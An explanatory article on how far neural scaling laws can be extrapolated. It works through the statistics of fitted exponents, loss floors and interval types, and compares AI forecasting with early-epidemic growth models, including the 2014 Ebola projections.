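# How Far Neural Scaling Laws Can Be Extrapolated: Uncertainty in Fitted Exponents and AI Capability Forecasts

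## What a scaling law predicts and what its error bars mean

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to a series of small training runs and use it to predict the result of a larger run before carrying it out. Forecasters also use these formulas, along with trends over calendar time, to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, describes scaling laws as surprisingly consistent over increases in computing power of several orders of magnitude. That record is the main reason to extrapolate them. How far to trust an extrapolation depends on how precisely the small runs determine the formula, and on several things that the small runs do not measure.

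### Loss, compute and the power law

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Assigning equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.4 nats. Researchers usually measure loss on text they held back from training, since a model can memorise what it has seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models.

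Three quantities describe the scale of a run. Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations the training takes, in FLOPs. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, use the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, so a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The simplest scaling law in compute is then

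L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and E is the loss floor, the level that L approaches at unlimited scale. The difference L − E is the reducible loss, A sets its height, and α is the scaling exponent. (The widely used Chinchilla fit has the same form but has separate terms for parameters and tokens.) Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α log C, a straight line with slope −α.

The exponent α can be calculated from the losses of two training runs if the floor E is known. Suppose E is 1.80, a run of 10¹⁸ FLOPs ends at a loss of 3.80, and a run of 10²⁰ FLOPs ends at 3.06. The reducible losses are 2.00 and 1.26. Their ratio is 0.63, whose base-10 logarithm is −0.20, and the runs are two factors of ten apart in compute, so the slope on log-log axes is −0.10 and α is 0.10. Each further tenfold increase in compute removes about 21 per cent of the remaining reducible loss, and halving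 it requires 2^(1/α), or roughly a thousand, times as much compute. At 10²⁴ FLOPs the formula gives a loss of 2.30. Drawing the line through the total losses, without subtracting E, would give a slope of −0.047 and a predicted loss of 1.98.

The line is straight only at intermediate scales. At very small scale the model is barely better than guessing and the curve is flat, while at very large scale the floor dominates. Zhao and Ren therefore treat an exponent as describing one family of models over the measured range. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, are stricter. They limit a fit to one network design, one source of training data and one training recipe, since changing any of these can reshape the curve.

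### Three horizontal axes

Forecasts of AI progress draw on three different graphs, and it matters a good deal what lies along the bottom of each.

In a plot of loss against scale, the horizontal axis is compute, parameters or tokens, which the experimenter sets. A laboratory can train at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, keep the data and recipe constant, and repeat a run that looks odd, none of which is possible with the other two graphs.

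When researchers plot task performance against loss, they are predicting from a quantity they cannot set directly, because loss is itself the outcome of a training run. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two systems with equal pretraining loss may differ widely in what they can do. Some researchers instead fit task error directly to scale, as *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) does for models that connect images with text.

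The third graph plots capability against release date. Its best-known version measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes successfully half the time. Release date is a stand-in for possible causes such as bigger budgets, better chips and new training methods. These all changed over the same period, and nobody can rerun 2024 with half the investment to see which of them mattered. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025, the same kind of data that others had read as exponential growth. They concede that the data alone cannot rule out either curve.

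Loss can also be plotted against calendar time, but the resulting trend is observational rather than experimental. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, plotted the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models against release date. The slope of that line is a rate per year, not a scaling exponent, because the graph doesn't include compute. A forecast of what AI will do in a future year often has to chain all these relations, from date to compute, from compute to loss and from loss to ability, and each adds its own error.

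### Confidence, prediction and credible intervals

An error bar on a scaling forecast can mean at least three things. Suppose a laboratory trains seven models, spaced half a decade apart from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPs, and their reducible losses scatter around the fitted line by about 2.3 per cent. For simplicity, suppose also that the floor is exactly 1.80 and the fitted exponent is 0.10, as before. The line then gives a loss of 2.60 at 10²² FLOPs, one decade beyond the largest run.

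The 95 per cent confidence interval around that figure runs from 2.55 to 2.65. It is an interval for the height of the line, which is the typical loss of many runs at that scale. If the laboratory repeated the whole set of seven runs many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true value, provided the power law and the assumptions about noise hold. This does not mean that the true value has a 95 per cent probability of lying between 2.55 and 2.65, although people often read it that way.

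A laboratory planning one large run needs the prediction interval, the range in which that run's loss will probably fall. Here it is 2.53 to 2.67, which is wider than the confidence interval for the fitted curve because it also accounts for noise in the new run.

A credible interval starts from a prior, which describes the parameter values that were plausible before seeing the data. With a prior that favours no particular slope, height or amount of noise, the 95 per cent credible interval for the typical loss is again 2.55 to 2.65. Unlike a confidence interval, it can be read as a 95 per cent probability that the typical loss lies in that range, given the prior and the formula. A prior that kept α close to 0.10, perhaps based on earlier model families, would narrow the interval, and one centred on another value would shift it. The interval for the next single run comes from the posterior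 predictive distribution, which adds the noise of that run and again gives 2.53 to 2.67.

The numbers agree because the example is a straight line with a known floor and well-behaved noise. In real fits, analysts must estimate the floor too, and they usually compute the uncertainty numerically. In a bootstrap, the analyst creates a new dataset by resampling the existing runs, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, or by simulating data from the fitted curve. Refitting the formula to hundreds of such datasets shows how much its predictions vary. A Bayesian analysis keeps the data fixed and treats the parameters as uncertain. It weights each combination of E, A and α by its prior plausibility and by how probable it makes the observed losses, then averages the predictions using those weights.

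Published bands are often confidence intervals when the reader needs a prediction interval. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison* computes its 95 per cent bands from the uncertainty in the fitted parameters and leaves out the scatter of a new model around the fitted curve. Bryant and Liu report bootstrap intervals from 200 resamples but warn against using them as prediction intervals. Such an interval measures the spread of the fit, shrinks as the number of runs grows, and does not account for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

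### Where the errors come from

Errors enter a forecast at five points.

1. Noise in the runs. Two runs with the same settings end at slightly different losses, because the random starting values or the order of the data differ. In one published set of language-model runs that Bryant and Liu reanalysed, 18 settings had repeats. The median spread was only 0.027 nats, but at three settings the repeats differed by 0.17 to 0.36, as much as the prediction errors that the analysts were trying to measure.

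2. Uncertain parameters. Even with the right formula, a limited set of runs leaves E, A and α uncertain, and a change in one can hide a change in another. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, trained an image classifier on up to 500 million examples and found that exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted its error rate almost equally well, once the floor and the height could adjust. The best fit was 0.24. The exponent that best predicted the error at one to two billion examples was 0.40.

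3. The wrong curve. If the true relation is not a power law with a floor, no choice of parameters will rescue the forecast, and more data of the same kind may only make the analyst surer of a wrong answer.

4. The link from loss to ability. An accurate loss forecast still has to become a statement about tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tests a neural network that forecasts task accuracy for training runs already under way. Its ranges should have held 80 per cent of the outcomes and held 77.6 per cent, which is a good result, though for a much easier problem than forecasting a model that nobody has begun to train.

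5. A change in the process. The line that Cotra and colleagues fitted fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. Any interval around the earlier line, however carefully computed, rests on the assumption that the line continues.

### The comparison with epidemics

Epidemiologists face a similar problem in the first weeks of an outbreak. They have a handful of data points and a growth law with an unknown exponent, and a health department has to order supplies before the curve becomes clear, much as a laboratory has to commit money to a large run before seeing the result. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (Chowell and Viboud, 2016) describes two ways in which so few points can mislead. The data may be too thin to distinguish exponential from slower growth, in which case the forecast range has to be very wide. Or the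 modeller may assume exponential growth from the start, so that the model can predict nothing else until the outbreak runs short of people to infect or behaviour changes. One remedy is the generalized-growth model in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase* (2015), C′(t) = rC(t)^p, which estimates the exponent p along with the growth rate r (C here counts cases, not compute).

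Epidemic forecasts can also have very wide ranges. In *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) projected that Michigan would have 4,100 reported Covid-19 cases a day six weeks after the first infection, with a 95 per cent range from 1,500 to 15,100. They call this a credible interval, but they used no local data to produce it. It is the spread of results from 10,000 combinations of parameters drawn from plausible ranges. They also note that sensational overestimates of the 2014–15 Ebola outbreak reduced trust in modellers. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015), a study of that outbreak, found that some widely used methods produce large errors and also overstate confidence, which makes the errors hard to notice.

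*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) found that the data often identify the final size of an outbreak poorly and its initial growth rate better. The loss floor is similarly hard to estimate, because small runs show the local slope of the curve but lie far from its end.

Very little work seems to apply epidemic growth models to AI scaling directly. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, fitting sums of logistic curves, which epidemiologists also use, to yearly counts of notable AI systems and research papers. Those counts track output over time, whereas scaling laws relate loss to compute. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, the Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser has likened talk of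 an AI slowdown to early reactions to Covid-19, but he was describing how people misread exponential trends and offered no method of estimation. Applying the statistical lessons of outbreaks to scaling laws is therefore mostly new reasoning, without a tested literature behind it.

Scaling laws differ from epidemic forecasts in ways that affect the arithmetic. Case counts grow, and a forecast of them can be wrong by any multiple, whereas loss falls towards a floor. In the worked example, only 0.80 nats of reducible loss remain at 10²² FLOPs, so if the law and its floor are right, no prediction for a larger run can be wrong by more than that. A small error in loss may not mean a small error in ability, however. Infected people also cause later cases, while one training run does not cause the next.

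The most useful difference is that a laboratory can repeat a training run and choose its size, while an outbreak happens once. In practice, laboratories seldom repeat runs. In the language-model dataset with the discordant repeats, 214 of the 232 settings had a single run. The advantage disappears when the horizontal axis is calendar time, because the history of AI, like an outbreak, happens only once.

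## How a small error in the exponent grows with distance

Noise in the small runs can make a fitted line slightly too high or too low, and can also make its slope slightly wrong. The error from a wrong slope grows as the line is extended, while the error from a wrong height stays the same. This matters because a forecast for a large model may extend several orders of magnitude past the data. For a straight line, a standard formula gives the size of both errors, and it applies directly when the analyst knows the loss floor. Usually the analyst has to estimate the floor from the same few runs, which can make the uncertainty intervals ten times wider.

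### The standard error of an extrapolated line

Let x = log₁₀ C and y = log₁₀(L − E). The scaling law is then the line y = log₁₀ A − αx. A laboratory has n runs at x₁, …, xₙ, with mean x̄, and each measured y differs from the true line by an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The sum Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² measures the spread of the runs along the x-axis.

Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared misses. That line passes through the point of means (x̄, ȳ), and its slope is Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Sxx. Its prediction at a new point x* is therefore a weighted sum of the measurements, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use to trace how an error in any one run reaches the forecast:

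ŷ(x*) = Σ hᵢyᵢ, with hᵢ = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx

Because the errors are independent, the variance of this sum is σ²Σhᵢ². Squaring the weights produces a cross term, but it vanishes because the deviations xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero. What remains is

SE of the line at x* = σ·√(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

The standard error (SE) of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have across many repeats of the whole experiment. The 1/n under the root comes from uncertainty in the line's height. The other term comes from uncertainty in the slope, and is the slope's standard error, σ/√Sxx, multiplied by the extrapolation distance d = x* − x̄. A single new run adds its own noise, so its prediction interval uses σ·√(1 + 1/n + d²/Sxx). To get a 95 per cent range, Penn State's course text *SLR Estimation & Prediction* multiplies the standard error by a value from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees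 of freedom. This value is close to 2 for large samples and higher for small ones, because σ is itself an estimate.

If ten runs are evenly spaced over the three decades from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPs, and σ is 0.01 in log₁₀ units (about 2.3 per cent of the reducible loss), then Sxx is 9.17 and the slope has a standard error of 0.0033. The t value for eight degrees of freedom is 2.31. The 95 per cent band on the line is ±1.7 per cent of the reducible loss at the centre of the data and ±3 per cent at the last run. It widens to about ±7 per cent two decades past the last run (d = 3.5) and about ±10 per cent four decades past it. The prediction intervals for one new run at those two points are about ±9 and ±12 per cent.

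The weights show which runs matter most. For the forecast four decades out, the largest run has a weight of 1.0 and the smallest a weight of −0.8, while the middle runs have weights near 0.1. A 2 per cent error in the reducible loss of the largest run passes into the forecast in full. (Where to place extra runs is a separate problem of design.)

### Why the error compounds

If the fitted exponent is wrong by δ, the predicted reducible loss at a distance of d decades is wrong by a factor of 10^(δd). This error grows linearly with distance on a logarithmic axis, which means that each further decade multiplies it by 10^δ on the ordinary scale.

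This effect is hard to see in the ten-run example because the exponent is estimated so precisely. Suppose instead that the standard error of α is 0.02. At the 95 per cent level, the exponent could then be off by 0.039, which multiplies the predicted reducible loss by 1.09 for every decade from the centre of the data. The factor is 1.20 at two decades and 1.43 at four, which is 1.20 squared, up to rounding.

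Distance here means the distance from the centre of the data, not from the largest run. If a laboratory's runs span three orders of magnitude, its largest model is already 1.5 orders of magnitude from the centre.

### The compute needed for a target loss

Planners often turn the question round and ask how much compute a given loss would take. Zhao and Ren invert the power law to get C = (A/(L − E))^(1/α). On the graph this means reading the line across instead of up, so a vertical error becomes a horizontal one after division by the slope:

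SE of log₁₀ C ≈ d·SE(α)/α

A percentage error in predicted reducible loss is divided by the exponent to give the error in required compute, which is much larger because language-model exponents in compute are small. With α = 0.10, cutting reducible loss by 1 per cent takes about 10 per cent more compute. In the ten-run example, the ±10 per cent band four orders of magnitude beyond the fit corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in compute either way.

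Suppose that α has a standard error of 10 per cent of its value and that the target lies five decades from the centre of the data. The estimated distance to the target then has a standard error of half a decade, and its 95 per cent range is roughly ±1 decade. For a central cost estimate of $100 million, that range runs from about $10 million to $1 billion. The true range is asymmetric because the distance is proportional to 1/α. An exponent at the low end of its range adds 1.2 decades, while one at the high end subtracts only 0.8.

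### Why A, α and E have to move together

So far this section has considered only the error in the exponent, α. A forecast also depends on A and E, and because the errors in all three are correlated, adding up their separate standard errors gives a badly wrong estimate of the forecast's uncertainty.

The errors in A and α are linked because A is the fitted line's value far from the data. In the ten-run example, A is the reducible loss at one FLOP, 19.5 decades below the centre of the data, so a small change in the line's slope changes A a lot. A is uncertain by a factor of 1.4 at 95 per cent confidence, and the correlation between log A and α is 0.999. A steeper line comes with a larger A, and the two changes almost cancel within the range of the data. An analyst who treated the two errors as independent would calculate that the forecast at 10²³ FLOPs is uncertain by a factor of 1.7, when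 the correct factor is 1.07.

Real fits show the same thing. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained language models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted the Chinchilla form, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, leaving out one run at a time. With AdamW, the most common training algorithm, A came out at 4,966 ± 4,612 and α at 0.49 ± 0.03. Yet the prediction error on the omitted runs was only slightly higher than on the runs in the fit. The refits lay along a curve on which A/N^α stayed constant. (The ± figures are the spread of the refits. Any two refits share nearly all their runs, so proper standard errors would be larger.)

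The choice of training runs can also link the fitted parameters. Many laboratories train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, often about 20, so N and D rise together. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that this design makes A and B nearly impossible to separate when α and β are close, although it determines a combination of the two well. A forecast at the same ratio can therefore still be good, but a forecast at a different ratio depends on the separate values of A and B, which the data barely constrain.

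Dropping the covariance is reasonable when the inputs are measured separately. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts a data exponent of γ/(2β). Here γ describes how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context lengthens, and β (not Chinchilla's β) describes how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance. The paper measures γ and β in different ways, whereas A, α and E come from one fit to one set of losses, so their errors are not independent.

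The delta method handles the links. It treats the prediction as locally linear in the parameters and computes

Var(L̂) ≈ gᵀΣg, with g = (1, C^(−α), −A·C^(−α)·ln C)

The vector g lists how much the predicted loss changes per unit change in E, A and α. The covariance matrix Σ has the variances of the three parameters on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Fitting software usually estimates Σ as σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹, where J contains the derivatives of each run's predicted loss with respect to each parameter. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* applies the method to a power law with a floor, fitted to models trained on up to 3 billion image–text samples. For a model trained on 12.8 billion samples, the fit predicted an accuracy of 79.6 per cent on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, with an interval from 78.8 to 80.4. Other researchers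 had measured 79.2. This result is encouraging, but it is only one test, and the measured model had seen its data about nine times, while the forecast assumed little repetition.

### How a higher floor hides behind a steeper exponent

The link between E and α causes the largest errors in long extrapolations. Suppose the ten runs follow the true curve from the earlier example, with E = 1.80 and α = 0.10. The reducible loss is then 2.00 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 1.00 at 10²¹. Raising the assumed floor to 2.00 lowers these values to 1.80 and 0.80. This is a drop of a tenth for the small run and a fifth for the large one, so the line through them is steeper, with an exponent of 0.117. Between these two runs, the old and new curves differ by at most about 0.014 nats, less than half the noise in a single run, but at 10²⁵ FLOPs they differ by 0.07 nats.

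Under the delta method, estimating the floor along with the other two parameters raises the standard error of α from 0.0033 to 0.034. The estimated floor has a standard error of 0.48 nats and a correlation of 0.995 with α.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Predicted loss | 95% band, floor known | 95% band, floor estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19.5 (centre of data) | 3.22 | ±0.02 | ±0.04 |
| 10^21 (last run) | 2.80 | ±0.03 | ±0.04 |
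| 10^23 | 2.43 | ±0.04 | ±0.20 |
| 10^25 | 2.20 | ±0.04 | ±0.40 |

Not knowing the loss floor barely widens the uncertainty band within the range of the data, but makes it ten times wider four orders of magnitude beyond that range. With a known floor, the band in nats stops growing because the reducible loss shrinks as the percentage error rises. This shrinkage no longer limits the band when the floor has to be estimated, and far enough out the forecast is only as certain as the estimate of the floor.

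Lourie and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. A comparison of two designs that extrapolates their curves far enough therefore depends mostly on poor estimates of the two floors.

Fixing the floor by assumption makes the other parameters look better determined than they are. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) holds E at 1.55 and reports that the choice mainly rescales the exponent. At E = 1.85 the exponent is about 0.3, with little change in the other coefficients. The confidence intervals come from refits that all use the same floor, so they leave its uncertainty out. Nor does it help to estimate E beforehand and then fit a straight line, because, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points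 out, the line needs an extremely accurate floor, which is often unavailable until the whole curve has been fitted. (Leaving the floor out altogether is a different error, one of choosing the wrong curve.)

*Skaling* (2026) fits the differences in loss between pairs of runs. The loss floor, E, cancels in each difference, so the shape of the curve can be fitted first and E recovered afterwards. On both datasets tested, this reduced most of the extrapolation errors of the Chinchilla form, which suggests that those errors come partly from how the floor is fitted and not only from limited data. However, the pairs reuse the same runs, so their errors are not independent, and a long forecast still needs a value for E.

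### When the delta method breaks down

The delta method assumes that the prediction is close to linear over the plausible range of the parameters. This assumption fails in the ten-run example when the loss floor, E, is fitted rather than fixed. A standard error of 0.48 gives E a 95 per cent range of 0.67 to 2.93, but the largest run has already reached a loss of 2.80, so the floor cannot be as high as the top of that range.

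A profile likelihood avoids the linear approximation. The analyst fixes E at a trial value, refits A and α, and records how well the best curve fits, then repeats this for many values of E to find which floors are consistent with the data. If the noise level is known, the 95 per cent range contains every floor for which the sum of squared misses, each divided by its noise variance, is within 3.84 of its minimum. If the ten losses lay exactly on the true curve, this range would run from zero to about 2.35, and the matching forecasts at 10²⁵ FLOPs from about 1.85 to 2.45. The range would therefore include a floor of zero, which the delta method had excluded with some confidence.

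Profiling takes little computation because, for any fixed exponent, the law is linear in C^(−α). *Universal scaling law* (2026) therefore solves for the height and floor directly and searches only over the exponent. For the Chinchilla form, the same method requires a search over two exponents. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) measured the benefit on noise-free simulated data. The fit's sensitivity to its parameters differed between the steepest and flattest directions by a factor of about 3.5 × 10¹¹ when all five parameters were free, and by a factor of about 11 once A, B and E had been solved for. Much of the larger factor comes from the parameters' different scales, but it still matters because an optimiser can stop before A and B have converged, and a covariance matrix computed at the wrong point is unreliable.

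An interval for the prediction can also be found by simulation. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026), which studies neural networks that predict the forces between atoms, draws 1,000 sets of parameters from a normal distribution with the fitted covariance, using logarithms for parameters that must be positive. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting predictions are the ends of the interval. The draws keep the correlations between parameters and allow asymmetric intervals. Because they come from a normal approximation around one best fit, they account for nonlinearity in the prediction but not for a likelihood that is far from normal.

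A profile or a simulation is most needed when estimating required compute. If the target loss is 2.20 and the floor could be 2.30, no amount of compute is certain to reach the target, so the upper limit is infinite. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found very large spreads even where the answer was finite. They divided the parameter space into boxes, discarded every box that provably could not contain a near-best fit, and examined the forecasts from the rest. On simulated data, two curves with fitting errors within 1 per cent of the best possible differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed for the same loss at 300 times the training range, which is only 2.5 decades past the last run.

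On four published sets of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei compared curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. These curves differed in compute by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard answers had fitting errors 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. The ranges are also not confidence intervals, because the cut-off was the standard procedure's fitting error rather than a value calculated from the noise in the runs. The 1 per cent tolerance in the simulated example was not calculated from the noise either, but it was strict, since a 95 per cent profile interval for an ordinary least-squares fit to 30 runs would admit any value that raised the squared error by up to about 14 per cent.

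### What the formula assumes

The analysis above assumes that the curve has the right form, that the errors are independent and that the noise is the same at every scale. Penn State lists these conditions for the straight-line formula and adds normally distributed errors, which matter more for prediction intervals than for the confidence band around the fitted line. It also requires the new point to lie within the range of the data. Extrapolation violates this last condition by definition, so its interval is only as reliable as the assumption that the power law continues beyond the data.

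The assumption that noise is the same at every scale is also doubtful, because small models are more sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that researchers choose before training. When Lourie and colleagues tried settings at random, 7.9 per cent of them came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Errors from poor tuning are also one-sided, since a limited search can overestimate the lowest achievable loss but not underestimate it. With four settings tried per scale, the researchers could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 per scale to get an accurate one.

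Tuning errors that shrink with scale change the slope of the fitted line. If the reducible loss in the ten-run example were 2 per cent too high at the smallest run, and this excess fell steadily to zero at the largest, the fitted exponent would be too steep by 0.0029. That is nearly as large as its standard error of 0.0033, and adding more runs tuned in the same way would shrink the standard error but leave the bias unchanged. Similarly, the errors are not independent when all the runs share one imperfect rule for setting the learning rate.

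When all three assumptions hold and the floor is known, the ten runs are enough to estimate the typical loss at 10²³ FLOPs to within 0.04 nats, less than 2 per cent of its value. Together they use about 2 per cent of the compute of a single run at that scale. A much larger miss probably comes from the floor, the shape of the curve or the way the laboratory tuned its runs, rather than from noise.

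## What early epidemics taught about estimating growth

Early case counts are often too few to show whether an outbreak is growing exponentially. Forecasters have often assumed that it is, and in several outbreaks this assumption led to large forecast errors.

### A growth law with an adjustable shape

The generalized-growth model treats the shape of the curve as something to estimate. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease*, borrowed it from demography:

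C′(t) = rC(t)^p

Here C(t) is the total number of cases up to time t, C′(t) is the rate of new cases, r sets the pace of growth and p, which lies between 0 and 1, sets its shape. With p = 1, new cases are proportional to the total, which gives exponential growth. With p = 0 the number of new cases a day never changes, and with p = 0.5 it rises roughly in a straight line. Separating the variables and integrating gives, for any p below 1,

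C(t) = (r(1 − p)t + C(0)^(1−p))^(1/(1−p))

The growth rate per existing case, C′/C = rC^(p−1), is constant when p = 1 but falls as cases accumulate when p < 1. With p < 1, the total therefore eventually grows as a power of time, t^(1/(1−p)), rather than exponentially.

Suppose that r is 0.4 per day and the outbreak starts with one case.

| p | Total cases, day 15 | Total cases, day 30 | Growth rate on day 30, per day |
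|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 403 | 163,000 | 0.40 |
| 0.96 | 217 | 18,000 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 110 | 2,700 | 0.18 |

Lowering p from 1 to 0.96 roughly halves the total on day 15 but divides it by nine on day 30. A seemingly negligible change in p can therefore affect a one-month forecast more than anything else in the model.

Chowell and Viboud used simulations to test what happens when an analyst leaves p out. They generated 500 random outbreaks from the generalized-growth model, with r = 0.4 and p set between 0.90 and 0.96, and added Poisson noise, the random scatter in counts of independent events. They then fitted both that model and an exponential curve to the first three, four or five generations of disease. A generation is the time from one infection to the infections it causes, which they fixed at five days. With p at 0.96, the exponential model's estimate of r became more biased as the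 data grew from three generations to five. The generalized-growth model's estimates stayed around 0.4, and their variance shrank.

This happens because a fitted exponential averages over a growth rate that keeps falling. In the example above, an exponential that starts at one case has a growth rate of 0.36 if it passes through the true total on day 15, and 0.34 if it passes through the true total on day 25. Extending the day-15 curve to day 30 gives 47,000 cases, 2.6 times the true figure, even though the data contained no noise. This error is smaller than the ninefold gap in the table because the lower fitted rate partly compensates for the curve's wrong shape. But it does so mostly within the range of the data, so the curve matches the data better than it predicts later cases.

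In the simulations, the exponential model's fit got visibly worse as the growth phase lengthened, so an analyst who checked the gaps between model and data would eventually have noticed the problem. But the poor fit is hard to see with three generations of data, which is when health departments most want a forecast.

### Why the pace and the shape are hard to separate

Taking logarithms of the model gives log C′ = log r + p·log C, a straight line with slope p and height log r at a total of one case. The estimates of r and p are linked in the same way as those of A and α in a scaling law. If most of the data lie at totals well above one case, a steeper line through them must be lower at one case, so a higher p comes with a lower r. Early in an outbreak, the total may have grown only ten- to a hundredfold, and the daily counts are small. If four new cases are expected in a day, the Poisson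 standard deviation is two, or 50 per cent of the expected count. The data then determine the current number of new cases fairly well but the slope poorly.

Viboud and colleagues fitted the model to 20 outbreaks. Some of their results are below, with 95 per cent confidence intervals from a parametric bootstrap.

| Outbreak | Data points | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 19 days | 0.30 | 0.98 (0.91–1.0) |
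| Ebola, Bombali, Sierra Leone, 2014 | 8 weeks | 0.09 | 0.94 (0.74–1.0) |
| Plague, Bombay, 1905–06 | 9 weeks | 0.11 | 0.86 (0.68–1.0) |
| Ebola, Guéckédou, Guinea, 2014 | 11 weeks | 0.12 | 0.71 (0.31–1.0) |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Uruguay, 2001 | 11 days | 3.2 | 0.42 (0.27–0.58) |
| Ebola, Kenema, Sierra Leone, 2014 | 8 weeks | 2.38 | 0.21 (0.06–0.36) |

Across the Ebola districts, p averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.14 to 0.97. The values of r can't be compared from row to row, because r is a growth rate per case only when p is 1. Kenema's r is 26 times Bombali's, yet at 100 total cases the two fitted curves give almost the same rate of new cases (6.3 and 6.8). At 1,000 cases, Bombali's rate is six times Kenema's.

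The same link between pace and shape appears when analysts refit a model to a single outbreak as data arrive. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, used the Richards curve, a different model that also has a growth rate and a shape exponent. Between the fits to data up to 25 May and up to 29 May, the growth rate fell from 0.557 to 0.236 and the exponent from 3.87 to 1.55. Both then rose again, but their ratio stayed between 0.142 and 0.152 over all seven fits. The data determined the ratio but not the two separate values, so the swings reflect uncertainty in the fit rather than changes in the disease.

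Uncertainty in p matters more for longer forecasts. Suppose an outbreak has reached 100 cases and is currently adding five a day, and p could lie anywhere in the interval for Guéckédou, from 0.31 to 1. After 10 days the total is between 154 and 165, so the value of p makes little difference. After 60 days the total is between about 510 and 2,000.

More data from the growth phase usually help. In *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017) refitted the model as if the epidemic were still unfolding. With the first 10 to 15 days of data, the interval for p ran from about 0.5 to 1.0, so they could not rule out exponential growth (p = 1). With 20 to 30 days, the estimate of p was around 0.6, and the interval lay well below 1. The model's ten-day forecasts tracked the rise in cases, while an exponential curve's forecasts got progressively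 worse.

These estimates of p depend on more than the disease. *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* (Tariq, Undurraga and colleagues, 2020) estimates p at 0.77 for the first 27 days of the epidemic and at 0.51 for May to July, when the government had brought back lockdowns. (The later fit used a model with an added upper limit, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.) Adding up counts from different places can also hide the shape of local growth. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) notes that the total Ebola count looked exponential during the first five or six generations, although growth in most districts was slower than exponential. The total kept accelerating as outbreaks began in new districts.

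### The Ebola projections of 2014

*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues), published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in September 2014, projected Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone. It used a spreadsheet model called EbolaResponse, which tracked people from infection through incubation and illness to recovery. Reported cases in the two countries together were doubling about every 20 days. The model projected that, if nothing changed, there would be 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correction for unreported cases.

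The US government's aid agency reported that the World Health Organization had counted 8,478 cases in Liberia and 10,340 in Sierra Leone by 21 January (USAID, 2015). The total of 18,818 can be compared with the uncorrected projection, which was 29 times as high.

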